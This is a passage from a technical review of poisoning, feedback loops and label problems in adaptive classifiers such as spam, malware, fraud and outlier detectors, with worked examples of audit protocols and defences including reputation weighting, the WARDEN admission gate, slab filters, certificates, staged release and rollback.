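The whole distribution of scores is the same in both cases. If drift is the cause, the detector may flag only 100 of the 1,000 items, so it has to raise its threshold until it flags 100 of the 145. Without labels, it must choose the same threshold when outliers are the cause, and it then catches only 100/145, or 69%, of them. In general, the largest share of outliers it can guarantee to catch is:

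α / (π + α(1 − π))

The denominator is the share of the stream that scores above the old threshold. With α = 0.10, the ceiling is 92% at a stream rate of 1%, 69% at 5% and 53% at 10%. A detector with labels could catch all the outliers in this example by keeping the old threshold.

A detector can exceed this worst-case ceiling on real data, but no detector is guaranteed to do so while also controlling false positives whenever there is drift.

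The same example shows why an operator cannot measure the base error from unlabelled data. The operator would see the same scores in both cases. But if the detector stored all 145 high-scoring items as outliers, all of those labels would be wrong in the case of drift, and 95 of them (66%) would be wrong in the other case.

### Recalibrating a detector without labels

Balachandran proposes certified decontaminated calibration (CDC) to control false positives despite this uncertainty. CDC estimates how many outliers the stream could contain and then limits how many items the detector flags.

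CDC estimates the share of outliers by comparing the scores of new items with those of a frozen reference set of ordinary items. With no drift and no outliers, about half of the new items should score below the reference set's median. If only 45% do, the estimated share is 1 − 0.45/0.5 = 10%. CDC then adds a margin for sampling error.

Suppose the result, with the margin, is 20%. Then at least 800 of every 1,000 items should be ordinary, and CDC sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 80 of the 1,000. Even if all 80 are ordinary, the false positive rate is at most 80/800, or 10%. A further margin allows for chance variation in the scores used to set the threshold.

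Drift that raises ordinary scores also leaves fewer items below the median, which increases the estimate and makes the threshold stricter. However, some outliers may also score below the median and make the estimate too small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are outliers. Without drift, 450 of the 900 ordinary items would score below the median, but drift has reduced this to 420. If 20 outliers also score below it, the total is 440 and the estimate is 12%, which is safely above the true rate of 10%. If 40 outliers do, the total is 460 and the estimate is 8%, which is too low, although the sampling margin might make up the difference.

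CDC therefore assumes that drift removes at least as many ordinary items from the lower half as outliers add to it. An operator cannot check this without labels, but can instead set an upper limit on the share of outliers as a matter of policy. The guarantee then holds for any kind of outlier, as long as their share stays within the limit, but a higher limit means that more outliers are missed. Both versions also assume that the recent items are independent draws from the same mixture, which is not true of bursts.

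Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where drift had pushed the old false positive rate to at least 12% and outliers made up no more than 10% of the stream. CDC kept the rate below 10% every time, even with bursts, and the average was 4.2%. But in the median run, it caught only 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled data would have, and for text the figure was 59%. Without the sampling margins it rose to 71%, so some of the loss came from allowing for limited data. CDC is useful for controlling false alarms, but it does not measure *a* or *b* or identify the wrong items in a store.

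### A protocol for measuring the admission curve

An operator needs labels, but only for a sample of items. The harder problem is to separate feedback from everything else that changes over time. If an operator simply watches one store, impurity and wrong admissions may rise together because outliers have stopped arriving. Setting the impurity deliberately avoids this:

1. Record the stream over a period that includes bursts and quiet stretches, along with the labels available at each moment.
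2. Audit a random sample of the items the system really admitted, using labels that do not depend on the classifier's verdict. This measures current impurity and supplies realistic examples of wrong items.
3. Make offline copies of the classifier whose stores contain known shares of those wrong items, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and 40%.
4. Replay the same batches through every copy and record what each one would admit. Restore each store after every batch so that its impurity stays fixed.
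5. Label a random sample of each copy's admissions, then fit *q*(ρ) separately for each stream rate, and for bursty and steady periods.
6. Predict the impurity of the real store in later periods that played no part in the fit, before checking the labels for those periods.

Every copy receives the same items, so any difference in what they admit must come from their stores. If two copies admit the same number of items, the items that both admit cancel out of the comparison. Auditors who only want the slope can therefore focus on items that one copy admits and the other rejects.

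The last step needs a simple baseline, such as a prediction from the stream rate and the admission quota alone. A fitted slope is useful only if it predicts later impurity better than the baseline does.

The replay must also use labels in the order they arrived. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) points out that researchers often train malware detectors on labels that did not yet exist when the test files appeared, which overstates how well the detectors would have performed. A replay also cannot reproduce every feedback loop. For example, an offline copy of a hospital alarm can show which patients it would have flagged, but not how they would have fared if staff had responded.

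### Releasing some blocked items at random

An analyst can audit blocked emails and malware without releasing them, by examining the items themselves. A blocked payment is harder to label, because the best evidence would have been a later dispute by the cardholder, and there is nothing to dispute if the payment never goes through. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reports that fraud teams commonly use these unverified blocks as examples of fraud when they train the next model.

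Some companies let a random sample of transactions through instead. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes control groups in which a company approves a fixed percentage of transactions regardless of their score. In the conference talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explained how such random decisions help the payment company Stripe evaluate its current models correctly and collect unbiased training data for new ones.

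The payment monitor described earlier blocked 80 frauds and 120 genuine payments out of every 10,000. If it released 5% of blocked payments at random, it would release about 1,000 over a million payments, of which 400 would be fraudulent. Each released payment would represent 20 blocked ones. The operator would learn that 40% of blocked payments were fraudulent, to within about three percentage points. If the average fraud cost $100, the released frauds would cost $40,000. The operator could save money by releasing fewer of the riskiest payments and giving each a larger weight, but a few heavily weighted payments would make the estimate less certain.

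The equivalent in a hospital is to withhold the model's predictions from staff for some randomly chosen patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, consider this the best approach statistically but say its ethics need examination.

Hospitals can sometimes detect a change in risk from untreated patients alone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either treatment decisions depend on nothing else that affects the outcome, or the bias they introduce stays constant. Suppose that 30% of all patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but only 20% of those whom doctors leave untreated do so. If the 10-point gap is constant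 and the rate among untreated patients rises from 20% to 27%, the hospital can infer a 7-point rise for everyone with that score, even without knowing the 30% figure. But doctors' trust in an alarm can change as they use it, which could change the gap.

Differences between human decision-makers can also substitute for random release. If a bank assigns applicants to its loan officers at random, lenient officers will approve some people whom strict ones would have refused, and the bank can see whether those people repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea and tests it on credit data with ten simulated officers. A fully automated system with a single model can't use this method because it has no such variation.

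### Labels that arrive late

Deng proves that even perfect audits of past decisions cannot establish anything certain about current ones unless the operator assumes some limit on change. If the labels still to come could be anything, the same audit results are consistent with an error rate of 0% or 100% in today's automated decisions.

Deng's rule makes the assumption explicit by requiring:

upper limit on past error + (maximum rise per period × average age of the labels) ≤ permitted error

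In one example, audits of 6,643 low-scoring online payments found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. After allowing for sampling error and the number of thresholds tested, the upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just below the permitted 2%. Because the labels were 15 days old on average, the payments qualified for automatic approval only if the fraud rate could not have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. The real rate that day was 1.5%, but the operator could not have known this at the time.

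More auditing gives better evidence but uses the analysts' time that automation is supposed to save. In Deng's tests on online payments with labels delayed by three days, analysts reviewed 27% of payments when the random audit rate was 5%. This fell to 23% at an audit rate of 10%, because better evidence allowed more automation, but rose to 38% at an audit rate of 30%. Deng simulated the audits on past data, and the best rate differed between datasets.

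An operator can also use the model's probabilities while waiting for true labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) counts an unlabelled item that the model considers 70% likely to be fraud as 0.7 of a fraud and 0.3 of a genuine payment, then replaces this with the true label when it arrives. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. On real data, the method sometimes recovered the share of positive cases detected, but it only partly corrected other measures, such as the share of flags that were right. Using it to measure *a* and *b* would also make the results depend on the classifier again, which the audit was meant to avoid.

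Prati and de Faria also recommend reporting no value when a period contains no verified examples of a class. Monitoring software often fills the gap with 0% or 100%, which produces sudden jumps unrelated to the classifier. The same precaution makes sense for bands of impurity with no audited admissions.

### Auditors who make mistakes

Suppose auditors wrongly reject 5% of correct admissions and overlook 10% of wrong ones. The measured share of wrong admissions is then:

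0.05 × (1 − *q*) + 0.90 × *q* = 0.05 + 0.85*q*

If the true values were *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.9, the operator would measure *a* = 0.067 and *b* = 0.765. The measured base error would be more than three times the true value, and the measured feedback would be too weak. These errors only partly cancel, so the operator would predict a resting impurity of 29% when the true figure is 20%.

If the operator knows both error rates, it can correct the measured share by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.85. It can estimate these rates by reviewing a random subsample a second time, more carefully. But the correction relies on auditors being equally likely to err on every item of the same kind. If they overlook mainly the wrong items that resemble those in the store, they will miss a larger share of wrong items as impurity rises, and the correction will understate *b*.

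*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) reports a similar problem in methods that use labelled data to guarantee a classifier's reliability. Wrong labels can make the guarantee stricter or looser than intended. The paper's correction also needs a model of how the labels go wrong.

Auditors should not see the classifier's output, because it may influence their judgment. Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe a project to update a model that predicts delirium in intensive care, where the model's predictions were hidden from the assessors to avoid influencing them.

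### How precise the estimate would be

Suppose the true values are *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.9, and the operator audits 3,000 admissions from a clean copy of the store and 3,000 from a copy with 20% impurity. On average, 2% of the first group and 20% of the second will be wrong. The standard errors are 0.26 and 0.73 percentage points. Since *b* is the difference between the two shares divided by 0.2, its standard error is:

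√(0.0026² + 0.0073²) / 0.2 ≈ 0.039

The 95% margin is therefore about ±0.08. With *a* fixed at 0.02, the predicted resting impurity, *a*/(1 − *b*), ranges from about 11% to 83%, so even after checking 6,000 items the operator cannot tell whether the store is tolerable or useless. Allowing for the uncertainty in *a* as well gives a similar range, from about 12% to 77%.

Using a more contaminated copy helps much more than a moderate increase in the number of audits:

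| Impurity of the two copies | Audits per copy | Margin on *b* | Predicted resting impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 20% | 3,000 | ±0.08 | 11% to 83% |
| 0% and 20% | 43,000 | ±0.02 | 17% to 25% |
| 0% and 60% | 3,000 | ±0.03 | 15% to 29% |

The last design works only if the admission curve is straight from 0% to 60%. An S-shaped curve could have the same values at 0% and 60% but several resting points between them, so at least some audits should be at intermediate levels.

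The calculation also treats the audited admissions as independent. If they come in bursts of similar items, they provide less information. In Balachandran's worst case for bursts, 3,000 items in groups of 100 provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, which would make the margin on *b* ten times wider. Spreading the audits over many bursts is therefore better than labelling a few bursts completely.

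Labeling even 6,000 examples can take a long time. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of automated attack investigation, found that security analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert, so 6,000 alerts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. For malware, *TESSERACT* (2018) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, 6,000 files would take 75 days.

### What is known about labels in five domains

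Labels can take anywhere from minutes to years to arrive. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company's employees received simulated phishing emails, and 30% to 40% of their reports arrived within half an hour. Malware labels take longer to become reliable. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites a study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in its samples. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay at days or weeks for card fraud and at months or years for some clinical outcomes. A prediction that a patient will have low blood pressure in the next 15 minutes can be checked once that time has passed, provided nobody treats the patient in the meantime.

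For intrusions, *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM estimate of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. This is a rough upper estimate of the label delay because it includes containment time. It covers only attacks that someone eventually found.

During these delays, a harmful case that has not yet been labeled can be mistaken for a harmless one. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) examined 20 accounts that its fraud detection method had flagged but that were not yet on the list of known fraudsters. All 20 had since been deactivated, and their case notes were consistent with payment fraud. A model trained on the original list would have learned to classify these accounts as legitimate.

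Published error rates are hard to compare because they often measure different things. In the phishing study, 68% of employees' reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam also count as correct. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false positives. The post advertises a product that sorts such reports and does not explain how Microsoft calculated the figure. The phishing study is better documented but covers only one company. An operator could not safely use either source's figures for another mail system.

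Hospital alarms show how much the definition of a wrong admission matters. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. But according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, meaning that staff need to intervene. An alarm can correctly report a brief change in heart rate that needs no treatment. Whether that alarm counts as a wrong admission depends on what the classifier is supposed to learn.

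*SIR-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that investigate security alerts, says that experienced analysts typically recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. The only source it gives for these figures is "SOC operational data", meaning data from security operations centres. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical centre may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, of which over 51% are false. If analysts perform at the middle of each range and 51% of alerts are false, about 23% of the alerts they confirm are false and 14% of those they dismiss are real attacks. These figures are rough and their sources are loosely documented, but they suggest that treating analysts' verdicts as the truth could badly distort an estimate of *a*.

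Malware labels change over time. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared VirusTotal-based labels with hand-made ones over four months and found that the accuracy of the VirusTotal-based labels fluctuated. Antivirus products changed their verdicts, and VirusTotal dropped from its reports some products that had correctly identified malicious apps. Any error rate for these labels would therefore need to be reported with the date it was measured.

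The least documented rate is the share of decisions that ever receive an independent label. Workloads suggest it is often tiny. By 2015, McAfee was receiving more than 300,000 malicious or suspicious programs a day, and a team that labelled 80 of them would cover less than 0.03%. Reviewing 17,000 security alerts at 10 minutes each would take about 70 full-time analysts a week. Each intensive care patient sets off around 950 alarms a day. Stripe reports that larger companies manually review a smaller fraction of their transactions.

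| Domain | Label error | Label delay | Share ever labelled | How attackers can reach the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | 21% to over 90% of user reports wrong | Minutes to days for user reports | Unpublished | Send mail, or report it from controlled accounts |
| Malware | Changes as scanners change | About 19 days for most threats | Unpublished, probably far below 1% by hand | Upload files to shared scanning services |
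| Card fraud | Unpublished | Days to weeks | Unpublished, and blocked payments rarely get a label | Make payments that imitate genuine ones |
| Intrusion detection | Analysts miss 10–15% of attacks and accept 20–30% of false alarms | Up to months | Unpublished | Send traffic to the monitored system |
| Clinical alarms | Depends on whether "correct" means valid or actionable | Minutes to years | Unpublished | No documented route |

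The last column describes the access attackers could have, not how often they use it. Nobody appears to have published the share of stored items that attackers supply, or measured *a* and *b* in a deployed system, in any of these domains. Payment companies that already release some blocked transactions at random may be the closest to being able to measure these quantities, since they see true outcomes for decisions that would otherwise never be labeled.

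## Defences and what they cost

Operators can defend an adaptive classifier by giving some contributors less influence, refusing to store suspicious items, limiting how far each item moves the model, or testing an updated model before using it. Each defence relies on something the attacker supposedly cannot change, such as a user's record or a set of clean data. Most also block or delay some of the learning that makes an adaptive classifier useful.

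### Trusting some reporters more than others

If a mail service counts every report equally, anyone with enough accounts can influence what its filter learns. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, proposed a filter that tracks each user's spam reports and relies on the users whose record is trustworthy. They tested it on complaints from a large group of real users and several weeks of email.

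Suppose a user's weight is their number of correct past reports divided by their total number of reports plus ten. A new account has a weight of 0, and a user with 40 correct reports out of 50 has a weight of 40/60, or 0.67. If 12 such users report a message as spam, their weights add up to 8. Two hundred new accounts could vote "not spam" without changing the result.

Relying on reputation assumes that the person who earned it still controls the account. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) reported that spammers were using bots to control large collections of compromised webmail accounts. The bots sent spam and voted "not spam" on spam that arrived. According to the paper, these false votes let spammers send from the same addresses for longer. In the example, 13 stolen accounts with good records would outvote the 12 honest users. A patient attacker could also earn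 good records by correctly reporting other people's spam.

The service also has to choose between speed and safety. Cloudmark, which says its filter serves about 180 million people, aims to classify a new spam attack from the first few reports. A quick decision protects everyone who has not yet received the message, but it gives a few trusted accounts a lot of power over the result.

Weighting reports by users' past accuracy gives legitimate newcomers little influence. It does the same to people with unusual tastes, because the majority will keep contradicting their reports on gray mail. The service also needs some way to decide which reports were correct. If it uses the filter's own verdicts, users who share the filter's mistakes gain weight, which creates another feedback loop.

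### Rejecting items that make the filter worse

An operator can also examine the item itself. Nelson and colleagues, whose padded spam made SpamBayes block legitimate mail, proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact. It draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing mail. It trains one copy of the filter on the 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the candidate message, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It does this five times, with new samples each time, and rejects the candidate if the average increase in mistakes is too large.

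The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Adding an attack message made the filter lose at least 6.8 correctly classified legitimate messages on average, while adding an ordinary spam message made it lose at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

Only about 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so even harmless spam could do noticeable damage. The candidate was one of 21 training messages, which made the test sensitive but noisy. Nelson and colleagues described the results as preliminary. They did not test legitimate candidates, so the experiment does not show how often the rule would reject good mail.

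The test assumes that the existing mail is clean and that any harm will show up on messages like those already received. Focused attacks violate the second assumption. An attacker might also split a dictionary across many emails so that the effect of each one falls below the cutoff.

Real drift can cause the test to reject examples the filter needs to keep up. Suppose spammers begin to use the word "invoice", which previously appeared mostly in legitimate mail. A filter that learns from the new spam will treat the word as stronger evidence of spam and may misclassify some old invoices in the validation sample, in which case the test would reject the new examples. The test is also slow, since each candidate requires ten small training runs.

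### A gate that never consults the store

Balachandran proposes a different admission rule, called WARDEN, for detectors that store apparent outliers. These detectors normally compare new items with their own store, which creates a feedback loop. WARDEN instead compares candidates only with a frozen reference set of ordinary items, using a fixed scoring method. The store's contents therefore cannot affect what enters it, and the feedback slope *b* is zero. WARDEN can still make mistakes, but they do not cause later ones.

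In the experiments, the reference set held 1,500 items and the stream arrived in batches of 64. The gate works in three steps:

1. It counts how many reference items are at least as unusual as the candidate, adds one and divides by 1,501. The result, *p*, is small for very unusual items.
2. It converts *p* into an evidence score, 0.1/*p*^0.9. A candidate more unusual than the whole reference set has *p* = 1/1,501 and a score of 72.
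3. It finds the largest number *k* for which the *k* highest scores are all at least 640/*k*, and admits those *k* items.

With these settings, the last step prevents the gate from admitting anything unless at least nine items in the same batch qualify together, because the highest possible score is 72 and 640/*k* does not fall below 72 until *k* reaches 9. A burst of outliers can meet this condition, but if outliers make up 1% of the stream and arrive steadily, they will almost never do so, and the store will stay empty.

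The third step also keeps the average share of wrong admissions per batch at or below 10%, counting a batch with no admissions as 0%. Balachandran shows that this limit alone would not protect the store. Suppose a stream contains no outliers, and a rule admits one ordinary item from each of 100 batches and nothing from the other 900. The wrong share is 100% in those 100 batches and 0% in the rest, so the average is 10% even though all 100 items in the store are wrong.

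The fixed standard of evidence protects the store over the long run because no item with a score below 10 can enter, however many others qualify. With 95% confidence in the reference set, fewer than 1% of ordinary items reach that score, so on average at most about 0.6 enter per batch. This limit stays the same even if the store becomes more contaminated.

Limiting false admissions to about 0.6 per batch does not guarantee low impurity in every stream. If the gate also admits three genuine outliers per batch, impurity can be at most about 0.6/3.6, or 17%. If it admits only 0.6 genuine outliers per batch, impurity can reach about 50%. Removing feedback sets *b* to zero, but the base error *a* still depends on how many outliers arrive.

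### What the gate achieved and what it cost

In the 4,800 runs of the main experiments, the gated store's impurity never exceeded 11.1%, while ungated stores often exceeded 90%. That maximum is one in nine, so the worst case was probably a store with one mistake among nine items. When Balachandran repeated the experiments with new random seeds, six stores exceeded 11.1%, all of them with fewer than ten items. Small stores aside, the gate made very few mistakes. In one analysis, only 0.2% of 400,000 admissions were wrong.

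The average false positive rate was about 5.7%, well below the permitted 10%. The detector allotted half of that 10% to the base score, which measures how far an item lies from ordinary data, and half to a comparison with the outlier store. But in the median run, its outlier detection rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of a detector that allotted the full 10% to the base score.

The outlier store barely improved detection. On average, the gated detector caught 62.6% of outliers, while the base score alone caught 62.3% with half the budget. An operator could have achieved nearly the same performance by removing the store and setting a stricter threshold.

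The 11-point gap partly reflects a difference in false alarms. The detector that used the full budget had a false positive rate that averaged 9.9%, went over 10% in 44% of runs and reached 15.8% in the worst one. The gated detector's highest rate was 12.1%. An operator with few analysts might accept lower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms.

These results make it unclear whether the detector should adapt at all. Balachandran also gave a detector thousands of additional ordinary items, all correctly labelled, and its AUROC changed by less than 0.005. If even perfect labels help so little, no defence can make adaptation worthwhile. The gated detector's AUROC never fell below a frozen detector's, but only because the gated detector ranked items by the frozen detector's score.

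The encoders in these experiments never changed, and other systems gain much more from new data. In ADAPT's Android tests, retraining on true labels greatly improved malware detection. An operator can measure the gain from new data by adapting an offline copy with audited labels. If the copy does no better than the frozen classifier, keeping it frozen and occasionally resetting its threshold would be simpler than defending a store.

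### Outliers disguised as ordinary items

Balachandran then tested the gate against an attacker who knows the detector's code and its reference set. The attack moved each outlier's features partway towards those of the nearest ordinary item in the reference set. The test used 12 settings in which outliers came in bursts and made up 5% or 10% of the stream, with 72 runs for each attack strength.

| Distance moved | Outliers detected | Ordinary items flagged | Highest impurity with the gate | Impurity without the gate |
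|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| 25% | 21.6% | 4.9% | 0% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 0% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 92.3% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 92.8% |

The gate's guarantees held at every strength, but the detector became useless. In the last two rows, it flagged ordinary items about ten times as often as outliers. Impurity stayed at zero because disguised outliers no longer looked unusual enough to enter the store.

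This is evasion, which a gate that controls admissions cannot prevent. The test may also exaggerate what an attacker could do, because it edited the features directly. A real attacker would need to build a file or payment that produces those features and still works. On the other hand, Balachandran did not search for the most effective attack.

The guarantee also does not keep an attacker's own items out of an outlier store, because only ordinary items count as wrong there. The attacker's items count as correct even if they resemble legitimate ones, so an attacker could use them to make legitimate items look suspicious, much as padded spam did with SpamBayes. WARDEN keeps false alarms under control because it compares the reference set with the same store and sets its threshold accordingly, but the attack would then reduce detection.

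### Limiting what an example can teach

Some classifiers update their parameters after every example, so a poisoned example can do damage immediately. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies this problem in a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. It compares filters that discard examples outside an allowed region.

The most obvious filter rejects examples above a certain size, meaning the overall magnitude of their features. It is a weak defence because the classifier learns little from examples it already classifies with confidence, so removing the largest examples leaves the attacker with the most useful ones. Suppose the classifier has a single weight of 0.5, which an attacker wants to raise to 1. With a learning rate of 1, a positive example of size *x* raises a weight *w* by *x*/(1 + e^(*wx*)). One example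 of size 1.63 is enough, whereas the attacker would need at least 8 examples of size 10, or at least 551 of size 20.

Another filter discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their labelled class, as estimated from clean data collected in advance. This works poorly when examples have many features. If the centres of two classes are 6 units apart and examples vary by about one unit in each of 100 directions, a typical example lies about 10 units from its own centre. A filter with a limit of 10 would discard about half of all genuine examples, but it would accept a mislabelled example placed at the opposite centre, only 6 units away.

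The "slab" filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres. With a limit of 2 units, it would reject the mislabelled example and keep about 95% of genuine examples. Wang and colleagues found the slab filter the strongest of the three filters on four datasets of medical records, film reviews and images. When attackers tried to reverse the classifier with 80 to 200 poisoned examples, it could stop them while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean data.

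In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied 10% of a stream at random positions. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter was set to keep 70% or 90% of clean examples. Looser filters let in more effective poison, and stricter ones removed so much clean data that the classifier learned too slowly.

The difficulty of the task mattered too. Wang and colleagues prove that with one feature and a size limit, an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most about 10% of the clean examples. They also describe a task with 10,000 features in which each clean example provides information about only one. The same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples in this task, because each poisoned example lowers 1,000 weights and a clean example raises only one.

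The slab filter depends on clean starting data and fixed class centres. If genuine examples of one class later moved 2.5 units along the line, a filter with a limit of 2 would reject roughly 70% of them. The experiments used fixed datasets, so they did not measure this effect. They also tested only attacks on overall accuracy, leaving backdoors and attacks on a single item for later work.

A classifier can also learn from every message and correct its thresholds afterwards. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. They expected this to work because the dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail and spam together. The filter no longer sent legitimate mail to the spam folder, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail.

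### Certificates against an attacker who reacts

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't rule out a more effective attack. A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack of a given kind. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated certificates for attackers who watch the model change and choose each item in response. They assumed that every incoming item has the same fixed chance, ε, of coming from the attacker, who can choose any item within an allowed region.

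The method assigns a number λ(θ) to every possible state θ of the model. For each state and each item the attacker could send, it then calculates:

damage in the current state + expected λ after the update − λ now

The largest possible result is an upper limit on the long-run average damage, because each update starts from the state the previous one produced, so the λ terms cancel. Any λ gives a valid limit, but some give a tighter one.

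A running average shows how this works. Suppose the true average is zero, and each new item *z* changes the estimate from θ to (1 − η)θ + η*z*, where η is the learning rate. The attacker wants to raise θ and can send values up to *r*. Let the damage be θ, and choose λ(θ) = θ/η. The expected λ after the update is θ/η − θ + ε*z*. Adding the damage, θ, and subtracting the current λ, θ/η, leaves ε*z*, which is at most ε*r*.

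An attacker with 5% of the stream can therefore raise the long-run average by at most 0.05*r*. This is close to the limit of 0.053 of a radius for the web detector, where the attacker could place points relative to a moving centre. The learning rate does not affect the long-run average displacement, although slower learning gives the operator more time to notice an attack.

Bose and colleagues computed certificates for simple classifiers of images and of chatbot answers, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. In the image tests, the certified limits were higher than the damage from any attack they tried, as valid limits should be. The best possible attack would do damage somewhere between the worst they observed and the certified limit, but exactly how much is still unknown.

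These limits apply to hinge loss, a measure of error that is at least 1 for every misclassified example. A certificate of 0.3 would guarantee that the classifier gets no more than 30% of examples wrong on average. A certificate of 1 or more would put no useful limit on the error rate. The size of the guarantee depended on the classifier's settings, and badly chosen settings left the classifier open to attack.

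Regularisation pulls the model's parameters towards zero at each update, which suppresses real information along with the poison. In a model that estimates a running average, a regularisation strength of 1 would halve the attacker's effect, but it would also halve the estimate of a genuine average. Bose and colleagues looked for a good balance by tuning this and other settings on related tasks, such as telling 4s from 9s, before using them to tell 1s from 7s.

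The certificates assume that honest data come from a fixed distribution, so they don't cover real drift. They also assume that the attacker's share stays constant. They limit only average damage, so a burst of poison can do more harm for a while.

### How a reference set goes stale

Nothing in the stream can change a frozen reference set, which makes it safe but also unable to follow drift. In Balachandran's experiments, the old thresholds flagged an average of 19.4% of ordinary items instead of the intended 10%, with rates from about 13% to 22% depending on encoder type.

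Shifting the reference set to the new average did not reduce the excess false alarms, because the spread of the features had changed more than their average. Correcting both the average and the spread with data known to be ordinary removed about 75% of the excess, which would bring the false alarm rate down to roughly 12%. When the detector had to estimate the correction from the stream, the correction removed only 38%, which would leave the rate at about 16%.

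WARDEN's low impurity also depended on a fresh reference set. Balachandran built it from ordinary items set aside from the test data, which had already drifted in the same way as the stream. A deployed system may have only its original training data. If scores were normally distributed and their spread had grown enough to raise a 10% false positive rate to 19.4%, the share of ordinary items beyond a 0.6% cutoff would rise to about 4.5%. The feedback slope would still be zero, but the base error could be several times higher.

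The operator therefore has to replace the reference set periodically, using labels that do not come from the detector. Adding whatever the detector classifies as ordinary would restore the feedback loop. If analysts can label 80 files a day, as in the estimate for an average company, labelling 1,500 new reference items would take almost 19 days.

### Testing an update before release

An operator can test each new version on a fixed set of trusted, labelled items and keep the old version if the new one does worse. A set collected before an attack avoids the problem in Kaspersky's experiment, where the test data contained the same poison as the training data. But the test helps only if the set includes the items that the attack affects. The altered copies of TikTok barely changed malware classifiers' overall accuracy, so testing on a general set would probably not have revealed the attack.

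Operators can test against a list of items that would be especially harmful to misclassify, such as popular apps and common business software. In 2013, a check against widely used printer installers might have caught Microsoft's faulty malware detections before customers received them. An attacker can still choose a target that is not on the list.

Slow poisoning can pass the test repeatedly. Suppose an operator accepts any update that raises the false positive rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points over the previous version. An attacker who causes that rise every week could take the rate from 0.5% to 5.7% in a year. With 1,000 legitimate messages in the test set, each update would add one mistake. Comparing every version with the original, and allowing a total rise of 0.5 points, would stop the attack after five weeks.

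That stricter comparison causes problems when legitimate data change over time. A new filter might fail the test because it does worse on types of mail that nobody sends any more, even though it does better on current mail. Old test data can also make a bad model look good, as happened with the random forest in the 2020 hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues.

A staged release sends an update to a small share of users or traffic first. If Microsoft's 2013 update had gone to 1% of customers and staff had noticed the errors at that stage, they would have affected thousands of customers instead of hundreds of thousands. Staged release works best for sudden, obvious failures, and a small stage may reveal little about ordinary error rates. If a service receives 6,000 legitimate messages a week and sends 1% of them through the new filter, a false positive rate of 0.5% produces about one mistake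 every three weeks.

The stage must also last long enough for labels to arrive, which takes days or weeks for card fraud and perhaps months for intrusions. Most users keep the old classifier during that time, even if fraudsters have already changed their methods. A backdoor can stay hidden for the whole stage. Kaspersky's researchers tied their backdoor to a particular date, and an attacker could choose a date after the full release.

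### Rolling back and starting again

If a bad update gets through, the operator can restore an earlier version of the model, provided they kept a copy from before the contamination began. Microsoft's investigators traced the poisoning to the day before the errors appeared, so a copy only a few days old would have been clean. The operator must also restore the training data, because a clean model retrained on contaminated data will learn the same mistakes.

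Slow contamination makes it hard to choose which saved copy to restore. In the mail filter with a base error of 2% and a feedback slope of 0.9, impurity reaches 4.6% after a year. Restoring the copy from four weeks earlier reduces it only to 4.3%. Restoring the original copy removes all of it, but also removes everything the filter has learned about that year's mail. Attackers can also trigger automatic rollback on purpose to stop a classifier from adapting, as with the false-alarm cutoff in the web detector.

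A periodic reset returns the classifier to its original state on a schedule, so nobody has to detect an attack first. Balachandran classes resets among the methods that offer no guarantees, but they could help when contamination builds slowly. If the operator resets that mail filter's store once a year, impurity works out to about 2.4% on average and 4.6% at its peak, compared with the 20% it would otherwise approach. Resets would do little for the outlier stores that filled with ordinary items within a few batches, because the operator would have to reset them almost constantly.

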